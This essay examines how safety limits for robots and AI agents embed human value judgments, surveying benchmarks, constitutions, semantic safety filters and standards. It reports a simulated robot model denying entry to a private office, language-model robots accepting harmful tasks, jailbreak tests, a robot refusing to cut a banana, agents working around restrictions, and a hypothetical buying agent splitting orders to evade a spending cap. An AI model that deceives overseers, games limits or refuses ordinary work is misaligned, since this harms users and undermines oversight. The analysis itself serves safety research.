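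A robot like this can do harm without hitting anyone. If it carries a full cup of water over a laptop, it can stay within every limit on force, speed and distance and still ruin the laptop. If it puts drain cleaner next to the cooking oil, someone may later pick up the wrong bottle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that prevent such harm and are hard to list in full. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

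Factory standards handle part of this by requiring an assessment of the whole application, including whatever the robot is holding, but a robot that accepts any request has no fixed application to assess.

### Asking models what is dangerous

Sermanet and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote a set of test questions named ASIMOV after the science-fiction writer who invented three laws for robots. Staging dangerous scenes with real robots would have been too risky, so they started from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw or a small child, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote instructions for the scene, some harmless and some dangerous. Other questions came from injury records at about 100 American hospitals and from ethical dilemmas, including some from science fiction.

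The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. A model's score is how often it matches the human labels on whether an instruction is undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's model at the time, scored 83.6 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers then tried to raise the score with "constitutions", lists of rules in plain language that the model reads before each question. They had a model write most of the rules, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being, based on the dangerous scenes. They also had it amend a rule by inventing a case where it gives a bad result and adding an exception. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery.

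In a second, hostile version of the test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution.

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal score (%) | Hostile score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Two rules about a "good person", amended | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 |
| 32 generated rules, amended | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
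| 128 generated rules, amended | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

The longest constitution is about the length of a short novel, but under normal conditions it did slightly worse than the two rules about a good person. Detail helped mainly when the model's own judgment was corrupted. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area still works for a model that has good and bad reversed, but "do what a good person would do" does not. The first row is not quite comparable with the others because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question.

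Models also have to interpret their rules. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana case a failure of common sense and the egg case a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a model has to use common sense when applying its constitution.

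### Harmful requests and misread rooms

Some users will ask a robot to do things it should refuse. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots whether each task on a list was acceptable for an imaginary robot with arms and a camera. The list included ordinary chores and 31 harmful tasks. HuggingChat accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1.

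All four chatbots accepted a task that involved taking away people's mobility aids without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes, so they were better at recognising the harm when it was named than when it was only described. The chatbots date from December 2023, and the researchers ran each version of the test only once. They treat a single accepted task as proof that a system is unsafe, a strict standard that they compare to how aircraft makers treat the failure of a critical part in early tests.

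The same team tested two language models for discrimination by asking them to choose how a robot should behave toward different kinds of people. Mistral 7B predicted that Jewish people and atheists would want the robot to stay far away, and GPT-3.5 predicted the same for autistic people. A robot that acted on these predictions would comply with any minimum separation distance, but the people it avoided could reasonably feel insulted.

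Newer models resist harmful requests much better in some tests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test released alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. It measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into breaking its rules. Google reported 99.5 percent resistance for its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, but not for the robotics model. At that rate, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and 200 independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. Rewording a request cannot get a robot past a force limit that a separate controller enforces.

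Tests with real machines have gone worse. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which researchers at Robocurve let three AI models control a pair of robot arms. Two were general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the third was MolmoAct2. The researchers repeatedly asked for five hazardous tasks and counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty of those were one model refusing one task, and the other 280 trials produced only two. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time. The count doesn't show how often the arms would have hurt someone, because a robot can attempt a hazardous task and be too clumsy to complete it.

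*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well when they read the descriptions, but when they controlled the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and became much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home, but the results show that a good score on written questions can be misleading.

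In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, even though it knew or suspected that it had. Kumar and Garrabrant had worried that a system with a good model of people might hide what it was doing, which a safety device such as a light curtain can't do even when it fails.

Researchers published several other household tests in 2026. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot a robot's unsafe actions at home, where a small error in perception or movement can badly injure someone. It describes safety monitoring for complex homes as underdeveloped. *SafeRelBench* (2026) focuses on how objects are placed relative to one another and on safety during a task as well as at the end. For example, a robot might carry the cup of water over the laptop before setting it down safely on the table.

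### Stacking the layers

Engineers usually respond to these weaknesses by dividing the work among several layers. Typically, a language model checks whether a request is acceptable and breaks it into steps, and an action model turns each step into movements. Below them, a conventional controller limits speed and force and keeps the arm from hitting things, whatever commands the other layers send.

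Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a reasoning model that takes in text, images, sound and video but produces only text, so a separate action model has to move the robot. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the company also released a test of whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the action model and flags impossible tasks. Other designs add a model used only for safety. *HomeGuard* (2026) uses one to identify risks that depend on the context of a household task.

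Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a separate module that checks every instruction against a constitution before it reaches the robot's body. They have not built the full system, but they tried the check on seven dangerous driving commands from an earlier jailbreaking study. A plain model caught five, and it caught all seven when given certain constitutions or extra prompts to reason and to ignore tricks. The result is encouraging, but seven cases are very few, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the safety brain.

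A language model can also watch for people, but it is a poor replacement for a laser scanner. Google DeepMind's models stop work when they detect someone entering the robot's area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on a test of human proximity, but a better score doesn't make the feature safety-rated. A robot that could injure someone still needs conventional protection such as a laser scanner.

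Azeem and colleagues describe safety layers with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer has holes but the next one covers them. This works well for collisions, because the scanner can still stop the arm if the language model fails to detect a person. For semantic harm, the lower layers offer hardly any backup because they have no information about what the objects are. A robot that gently hands a toddler a knife passes the speed and collision checks, so only the layers that recognise knives and toddlers can stop it.

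### Turning common sense into a constraint

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects the two kinds of layer more tightly. In this system, a language model writes constraints for each scene, and a safety filter enforces them, changing the robot's commands only as much as necessary.

The system first builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images that record colour and depth, then separates and labels the objects. It queries GPT-4o, a language model, about each object, given what the robot is holding. If the robot is holding a cup of water and the object is a laptop, the answers are that the cup must not pass above the laptop, that the arm should move cautiously near it, and that the cup must stay upright. The system repeats the questions about position several times and takes the majority answer.

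The filter can't use the word "above", so the system turns it into a shape. It copies the laptop's outline to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth column around the original and the copy. A function g equals 1 on the surface of the column, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside. The safe states are then those where

h = g − 1

is zero or positive, just as for the cart approaching a wall. The instruction to be cautious sets how fast h may fall. In one demonstration the normal limit was h² per second, and the cautious limit was a quarter of that.

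Suppose the column extends 20 centimetres from the laptop's centre and the cup moves straight toward that centre. In the simplest version, g is (x/20)² when the cup is x centimetres away. At 40 centimetres, h is 3, so the cup may approach at up to 45 centimetres per second normally and up to 11 with caution. At 30 centimetres, the limits are about 10 and 2.6. At 20 centimetres, both limits are zero, so the cup stops at the edge of the column.

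Brunke and colleagues had a person steer a real robot arm by remote control through three tabletop scenes. They compared their filter with no filter and with one that prevented only physical problems such as collisions. They recorded five runs for each combination, and the table shows the average share of time the arm violated any constraint.

| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter (%) | Physical filter (%) | Semantic filter (%) |
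|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | Cup of water | 70 | 65 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65 | 51 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59 | 42 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49 | 31 | 0 |

The physical filter was enough for a dry sponge, but it did almost nothing to keep a candle away from balloons. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised can on a stove. In a small test of moving a bottle, users completed 132 deliveries per hour with the semantic filter and 120 without it.

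The zeros in the last column mean only that the arm obeyed the constraints it was given, not that those constraints were right. The researchers separately compared GPT-4o's answers with a list of more than 50 correct constraints. The model found 99 percent of them, but 40 percent of the constraints it proposed were wrong because they were unnecessary. When the researchers asked for all the constraints at once, it found only 78 percent, and 71 percent of its proposals were wrong. The researchers had also adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on their data, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar home.

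An unnecessary constraint makes the robot take a detour or give up, but a missing one is more serious because the filter has nothing to enforce. A constraint can be missing because the system labeled a laptop as a book, or because someone put a phone on the table after the robot mapped it, since the method assumes that only the robot moves things. The filter also treats keeping the cup upright as a strong preference that it weighs against following the user's command, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover tilting.

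This arm would still avoid collisions if the language model failed completely, so the physical layer does not need a human model. The semantic layer draws on learned human judgments. The laptop constraint rests partly on the fact that water damages electronics and partly on the assumption that the owner would rather the robot took a longer route than risked a spill. GPT-4o learned such priorities from text that people wrote. The system sets the constraint before the arm moves, as a committee does with a force limit, but the language model makes a new judgment for each scene and nobody reviews it.

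### Would a narrower robot do?

Someone who distrusts these learned judgments could restrict the robot's tasks or write a longer list of constraints. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if developers can't show that a general model is safe, it may be appropriate to approve robots only for particular operational design domains, as with self-driving cars. A good test of this idea is a home-care robot that helps an 85-year-old woman who lives alone and uses a walker.

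Restricting what the robot can do would help a lot here. A robot that only brings closed bottles and a tray from the kitchen, slowly and along a fixed route, needs little common sense. The woman's family can lock away the knives and drain cleaner. A nurse can enter a nut allergy as a setting, much as F-16 pilots choose their safety margin with a switch. All four chatbots accepted moving her walker out of reach, but a rule against it would prevent this, provided the robot recognised the walker.

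A longer list is also practical. Brunke and colleagues considered 12 spatial relationships, such as "above" and "around". With 100 kinds of household object, there are 118,800 combinations (100 × 99 × 12) of a held object, a nearby object and a relationship. At ten seconds each, one person could review them all in 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work. Any manufacturer could afford that, and engineers could then use the list in every home without asking a language model what is dangerous.

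But many answers depend on the people involved. The woman may want the walker in the hall because guests are coming. If her son asks for the same thing while she is asleep, the robot should probably leave it by the bed. Bringing her a knife to peel an apple is fine unless her grandson is in the room. Accounting for ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a child is present or whether she has agreed, would multiply the list by 1,024, to more than 120 million cases. General rules could cover many of these at once, but something would have to interpret them. In the ASIMOV tests, using 128 rules instead of Asimov's three laws raised the normal score by less than three points.

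Restricting which tasks a robot can do is a good solution for a robot that fetches things, and care providers would be sensible to start there. However, the robot can then no longer take open instructions, and someone who can no longer manage alone may need help with the tasks that were left out.

Some of those tasks also require forces near or above the physical limits. A robot that supports a quarter of a 60-kilogram person's weight as they stand up has to push with about 147 newtons, slightly more than the 140 newtons that factory limits allow for clamping a hand. The pain studies behind those limits tested healthy adults, so they offer little guidance on how firmly a robot may hold a frail person.

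### Standards for care robots and humanoids

ISO's standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, well before language models controlled robots. It covers robots that do household tasks, physically support people or carry them. Humanoids add another problem because they have to balance on two legs. Cutting the power makes many factory machines safe, but it makes a humanoid fall, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. In 2025 an ISO committee was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively balance. Because it concerns workplaces, it would not settle what a humanoid may do in a home.

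The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, replaces the Machinery Directive. The directive already required manufacturers to minimise operators' psychological stress. The regulation goes further in its section on moving parts, which covers both the risk of contact and the stress of interacting with a machine, for people who work with the machine and those who only share a space with it. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour evolves must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do.

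The regulation sets no numerical limit on stress, and an inspector can't measure stress with a force gauge. Even so, a robot may not need a model of people's feelings. Its maker could turn people's reactions into a fixed limit, as the F-16's designers did with pilots' anxiety. The maker could test different approach speeds on volunteers and choose one that most of them find comfortable. This would work less well in a care home, where a resident with dementia may be terrified by an approach that every volunteer found comfortable. To allow for her, the robot would need either a carer to change its settings or some ability to recognise that she is afraid.

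## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Of the seven cases, only language-model robots write some of their own constraints. The other machines apply numbers, maps or rules that people set before the machines started work. In the table, a fixed fact about people, such as a walking speed, does not count as a human model.

| Case | Sensed at runtime | Constant, map or rule | Who chose it | Traded for safety | Who is protected | Human model running? | Typical failure |
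|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The robot's speed, sometimes force | Pain limits for parts of the body | ISO committee | Speed of work | Healthy working adults | No | An engineer overlooks a place where a hand could get trapped |
| Separation distance | A person's presence or distance | Walking and reaching speeds | ISO committee | Production and floor space | People the employer lets in | No | Someone works inside the guarded area |
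| Distance between cars (RSS) | Distances and speeds | Response times and braking rates | The developer | Traffic flow | Road users, but pedestrians less where cars have priority | Not in the formula | A driver brakes harder than the formula assumes |
| Driving domain and pulling over | Position, faults, collisions | A map and a scale of fallbacks | The developer | Traffic flow and service | People close to the car | Yes | The car stops or moves in the wrong place |
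| School buses | The bus and its signals | A duty to stop, ranked among other rules | Lawmakers; the developer ranked it | Journey time | Children | Yes | Another rule overrides the duty |
| Drone zones | Position and time | A map of zones | The manufacturer, later the authorities | Freedom to fly, rescue time | Aircraft crews, sensitive sites | No | The map lacks a zone, or the pilot ignores a warning |
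| Language-model robots | Objects, people and requests | Physical limits, plus rules in words | Engineers and the model | Usefulness | Anyone the model recognises as at risk | Yes | The model misreads the room |

### Which kinds of value-freedom survive

With contact limits, separation distances and drone zones, the machine makes no value judgments while it runs, which may be what people mean when they call a limit value-free. It only compares a measurement with a stored number or boundary. Cars make nearly as few. RSS is arithmetic, and a robotaxi that pulls over follows a scale its designers wrote. But designers can't examine every situation in which their rankings will apply. By Waymo's account, its cars gave priority to keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it, and presumably nobody at the company wanted that. The cars didn't weigh the options themselves, but they followed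 a priority that no person had considered. Language-model robots do make value judgments while they run, because the model decides in each new room whether avoiding a possible spill is worth a detour.

The claim that these systems run no model of people is strictly true only of drones. Cobots and light curtains rely on fixed facts about human bodies and movement but use no information about any particular person, so the claim is true of factories in all but the strictest sense. It is weaker for road vehicles because, although the RSS formula needs only constants, the robotaxis in San Francisco and Austin also ran software that predicted what people would do. Language models contain much richer information about people, learned from text.

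Setting pain limits and no-fly zones clearly involves value judgments. The likeliest exception is a limit that comes from physics, such as the distance a cart needs to stop before a wall, but even this requires a judgment because an engineer has to choose a braking rate, and brakes vary. With the median rate, a cart running at its limit would hit the wall about half the time. Assuming a lower rate makes the cart safer but slower. The formula contains no value judgment, but a usable limit needs a safety margin, and physics doesn't determine how large it should be.

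Structural engineers choose such margins explicitly. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes a method in which a building is safe if a function of its loads and strengths is at least zero, the same form as the cart's safe set. Before checking the sign, engineers increase the loads and reduce the strengths by safety factors. Part of a factor covers uncertain measurements, and part reflects how much people will be in or around the structure. The resulting number therefore combines what the engineers know with what they think is at stake, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

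None of the seven limits, then, is value-free in the sense of having no value judgment behind it.

### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers call the general version of this point the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

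A simple calculation shows how this works for a robot. Suppose the robot gains 1 unit of value by moving when its path is clear and loses C units by moving when someone is in the way. Let p be the probability that the path is clear. On average, moving is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p)C > 0, or p > C/(1 + C)

If C, the weight given to an injury, is 1,000, the robot should move only when it is at least 99.9 percent certain that the path is clear. Someone who thinks an injury is ten times worse would set C at 10,000 and require 99.99 percent certainty, which allows a tenth as many mistakes. People still have to choose C even if better sensors make the robot more certain.

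Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who only declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable will give one of them the wrong answer. Applying the strictest user's standard doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for everyone else.

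Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical reason to doubt that scientists can leave all the value judgments to others. Scientists make some of these judgments before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes liver cancer in rats. Three groups of experts examined the same slides, one each in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. The last group, seven pathologists, had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Counting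 doubtful cases as cancer would tend to make regulation too strict, and counting them as harmless would tend to make it too lax. Scientists also disagreed about whether there was a safe dose, and with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not detect a 1 percent rise in cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

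The pain studies behind the contact limits involved similar choices. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), volunteers first practiced distinguishing slight pain from discomfort. Teaching them to draw that line a little earlier would have lowered the limits. The film that measured pressure didn't cover the whole face of the plunger, so the researchers estimated the missing values with smooth curves, whereas the Mainz team had used straight lines. To respect personal boundaries, the researchers also didn't test women at the chest muscle, so the data for that point come only from men.

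Not everyone accepts the argument from inductive risk. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that it doesn't show that an ideal scientist would have to make value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, replies in effect that real scientific advisers have to make them for practical reasons. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, separate whether evidence supports a hypothesis from whether the hypothesis is good enough to act on for some purpose. They think social values belong only in the decision to act. They warn that if values could also set the standard of evidence, nothing would clearly stop people from lowering it until they got the answer they wanted.

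This worry about science is reasonable, but it doesn't support the view that safety limits are value-free. A committee that sets a limit is deciding how machines should act, so values belong in its decision even on Uygun Tunç and Tunç's view. MacGillivray (2019), another critic of the argument, wants risk assessors to keep values out of their estimates and account for them in a structured analysis of the decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, respond that research involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The two sides disagree about where the value judgment enters, but both place it before anyone publishes a limit.

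### Can a committee leave the decision to others?

Researchers who study pain can largely follow Jeffrey's advice. Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that gives a limit for any chosen percentile of workers and any mix of men and women. Zanella and colleagues consider statistical thresholds for each part of the body an improvement on the single figures in ISO/TS 15066.

The model gives a much higher limit at the breastbone for men than for women. Choosing a figure between the two is the kind of decision that Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave to someone else, but a committee that has to publish one number must make it.

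The standards body could instead publish the whole curve and let each factory choose a point on it. IEEE 2846 similarly leaves braking rates to carmakers. But Jeffrey's doctor decides on behalf of the child, whereas a factory owner would be deciding how much pain other people may feel, and would make more money from a faster robot. Publishing one number takes the decision away from the party that profits from a high limit, and it gives inspectors something to check. The drawback, as Jeffrey pointed out, is that a single standard will be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

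A single number can also look more certain than the evidence behind it. Clausen and Cantwell illustrate this with an imaginary chemical that doesn't harm rats at doses up to 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists commonly divide such a dose by 10 to allow for differences between animals and people, so they would treat anything below 0.4 as safe. But the statistics in the example show only that the highest harmless dose for people is probably between about 0.15 and 33. Dividing by 10 may be sensible if regulators have to decide now, but it means they will approve some doses that the statistics can't show to be safe.

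Giving the machine probabilities doesn't avoid the decision either, because someone still has to set the maximum risk for the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set it, although they expect people to demand considerably more of machines.

### Does every tool contain a value judgment?

Someone might accept all this and find it trivial. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils reflects a wish to prevent fires, but nobody would call it a store of human values in any interesting sense. If "precompiled value judgment" means only that somebody wanted robots not to hurt people, the term applies to nearly everything engineers make and does little to settle whether safety needs a model of human values.

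This objection is right about the general aim of not hitting people, which hardly anyone disputes. The idea becomes substantive under three conditions, none of which the kettle meets: reasonable people would choose different numbers, the choice changes who gets hurt, and the limit needs revision because its users or their values change.

Contact limits meet all three. Han and colleagues found that their subjects began to feel pain below the ISO limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. An expert could therefore use the results from these 40 men to argue for either a lower or a higher limit. A limit based on men's thresholds exposes more women to pain, and a limit that suits factory workers needs revision before a robot uses it in a care home.

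The assumptions in RSS also involve a trade-off, since assuming a lower braking rate for the car in front allows faster traffic but puts the people behind at higher risk. Clausen and Cantwell discuss a simpler rule, that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would probably be too short for people who react slowly, and four would add unnecessary safety if three is enough. Facts about brakes and reactions narrow the choice, but choosing three also requires a judgment about how much a quick journey is worth. Self-driving cars raise other kinds of choices too. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think*, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University point out that a car can't always be as safe as possible and obey the law, for example when everyone around it is speeding. They think developers could defend either priority.

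Drone zones involve a value judgment, since DJI first blocked flights in them and later only warned pilots. Robotaxi fallbacks also involve one, because they divide risk between people beside the car and people waiting for an ambulance. With language-model robots, people can disagree even about what counts as harm.

The objection is stronger in the other two cases. Few people would disagree by much about a factory's separation distance, though the difference does determine whether the fastest workers are protected. Nearly everyone agrees that cars should stop for school buses, but people disputed whether Waymo should keep operating during school runs while its cars were getting this wrong.

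Finding the value judgment also gives people outside the company a specific design decision to question. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) discusses one such decision, a self-driving car's trade-off between making accurate decisions and making quick ones, though this doesn't correspond neatly to the trade-off between safety and efficiency. People can question a braking rate or a percentile in the same way, once they know that someone chose it.

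### Why crude limits work

Many of these numbers are rough, and some rest on poor data, yet machines that use them work near people every day. Four conditions help explain this: harm correlates with something a sensor can measure, stopping is usually safe, someone controls the setting, and people revise the rule after accidents.

A safety limit can be rough if the harm rises with something the machine can measure. Pressing less hard on a hand never hurts it more, so an engineer who doubts a force limit can lower it. Clausen and Cantwell note that safety factors in toxicology rely on the same assumption, that a smaller dose is never more dangerous. Separation distances meet this condition, and so does RSS for collisions. The fallback rules meet it only in part, because a car's sensors can't measure how a blocked street affects a patient elsewhere. Drone zones also meet it in part, since distance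 from a runway is related to the risk of hitting a plane, but distance from a prison doesn't show whether a drone is carrying drugs. The condition fails for school buses, where a car can keep its distance and still do wrong. It also fails for the semantic harms of language-model robots, such as bringing a knife to a toddler, which moving more slowly doesn't prevent.

In a factory, stopping nearly always reduces the danger. The main exception is a trapped hand, because the robot can keep pressing after it has stopped. This is one reason to set a separate limit for clamping. The law requires vehicles to stop for a school bus. A drone that stays on the ground can't hit anyone, but a rescue team may need it in the air.

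Cars generally have no reliably safe way to stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, from sudden ice to passengers interfering with it. They also found that European rules and the main standards barely cover how it should start moving again. A remote operator may have to decide whether leaving the car on the shoulder is riskier than moving it, perhaps with incomplete data and after hours with nothing to do. Designers who can't settle that question in advance leave it to a person during operation. A language-model robot can stop safely if it is an arm on a table, but not if it is helping someone stand up.

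Factory robots work in a controlled setting, unlike vehicles on public roads. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 excludes robots that interact with the public, consumer products and equipment for lifting people. It also excludes environments such as nuclear facilities, explosive atmospheres and extreme climates, whereas the 2011 edition had no list of excluded environments. These exclusions are part of how the committee made a single set of requirements workable.

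*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes traffic as practically an open world, in which developers can't foresee every situation. Making the car very cautious would cover more of these situations, but it would sacrifice the mobility people want from it. An operational design domain gives developers some control by restricting where and when the car drives, though it can't restrict what other people do there. Drone makers have even less control, because anyone can buy a drone and take it anywhere. A robot that accepts open-ended instructions in a home has to deal with whatever objects, visitors and requests it encounters there.

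Revision lets people improve a limit without fully justifying it. Clausen and Cantwell compare this process to a blindfolded person looking for the top of a hill by feeling the slope at each step and forgetting the route. The person may end up somewhere high but couldn't explain why it is the right place. ISO's walking speed, which the committee defends as "time tested", seems to have a similar history. Revision has been slow for the pressure limits but faster in other cases, such as Uber's braking delay and DJI's zone around Washington.

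For this to work, engineers have to trace an accident to a rule, change the rule, and be confident that the change will apply next time. Waymo did the first two for school buses, but its cars kept passing them. Robots that use language models are even harder to correct. If a model omits the rule that a cup must be kept away from a laptop, engineers can add it. But the model generates its other constraints anew in each kitchen, so correcting one mistake gives little assurance that it won't make others.

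## Whether such limits could contain open-ended AI

Robots are not the only machines that now take open instructions. Software agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems, and their users usually give them a goal and leave the steps to them. Someone who doubts that safety envelopes could contain such agents, or more capable AI later on, could argue as follows:

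1. An envelope needs a measurable stand-in for harm, such as force.
2. It needs a domain that people can describe in advance, such as a factory floor.
3. It needs a safe fallback, such as stopping.
4. It needs a machine that doesn't search for ways around the limit.
5. Open-ended AI lacks all of these.
6. So value judgments made in advance cannot cover it.

The premises are easier to judge on a concrete task. Suppose a bakery that supplies schools puts an AI agent in charge of choosing suppliers, negotiating prices, placing orders and paying invoices.

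### An AI that buys flour

A spending cap is the obvious limit for an AI that buys a bakery's ingredients, and it does limit how much money the bakery can lose. But the cheapest flour may come from a mill that also processes peanuts, and it could kill a child with a peanut allergy. Spending less on flour can therefore increase the danger, whereas lowering a robot's force limit makes the robot safer.

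Anthropic has tried something similar by having a Claude model run small shops in its offices. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value in the first phase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared during the second phase. But legal problems and manipulation by customers continued, and profit figures don't reliably reflect either.

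The bakery's domain is fairly easy to describe, since it buys perhaps a few hundred products and a manager can approve the suppliers. The agent's methods are harder to list. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that there may be several ways to reach the same goal, and that permission for one need not cover another. An agent that has to cut the cost of flour could compare prices itself, or it could send the bakery's recipes to an outside service for analysis, which the manager did not consider when approving the goal.

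Not buying anything is a safe fallback if the bakery has enough stock. Say it uses 100 kilograms of flour a day, a manager needs 2 days to notice that the agent has stopped and take over, and a new delivery takes 7 days. With nothing already on order, the bakery can safely switch off the agent as long as

h = stock − 100 × (2 + 7)

is zero or positive, so it needs at least 900 kilograms. This has the same form as the safe set for the cart approaching a wall, and it can fail in the same way. If a strike doubles the delivery time to 14 days, 900 kilograms is no longer enough and the bakery needs 1,600. The owner also has to decide how much storage is worth paying for to make shortages rare. A fallback exists, then, but only because people prepared it for this task.

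The premise about searching most clearly separates agents from factory robots. A robot arm doesn't look for gaps in a light curtain, but an agent limited to £500 per order might split a £2,000 order into four, with no ill intent, to get the flour delivered. A daily spending limit would stop this, but the agent could still sign a five-year contract at £400 a month, committing the bakery to £24,000 without a single large payment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

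But searching doesn't defeat every limit. If the payment system rejects everything above £500, no choice of orders can get a £501 payment through, just as no command can get a machine past a sound safety filter. Searching becomes a problem when the limit doesn't match the harm people want to prevent, or when the agent can bypass enforcement. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use.

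The fifth premise is too strong for purchasing, because the bakery has a partial proxy for harm, a domain it can mostly describe, a fallback it can pay for, and some limits that hold however hard the agent searches. Limiting an assistant that accepts any request is much harder.

### Approving one use at a time

One response is to approve such an assistant only for specific uses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending operational design domains from self-driving cars to AI in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model because it has too many possible applications. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle.

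Khlaaf's domains describe the application, the people involved, how the system interacts with the world, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. Her starting list has 17 areas of application, from journalism to defence. A company that deploys one model for several purposes would need a separate risk assessment for each.

She also objects to treating safety as value alignment. In her terms, alignment means that a system does what people intend, which engineers would call a requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, including when it does what its owner intended. The bakery's owner might want the agent to pay small suppliers as late as the law allows. An agent that did this would be aligned with the owner but could still drive a farm out of business.

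Separating the two still leaves value judgments, because an assessor has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf concedes that this is hard for machine learning, because nobody can quantify its failures as engineers do for simpler control systems. She adds that formal methods don't transfer easily to learned models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

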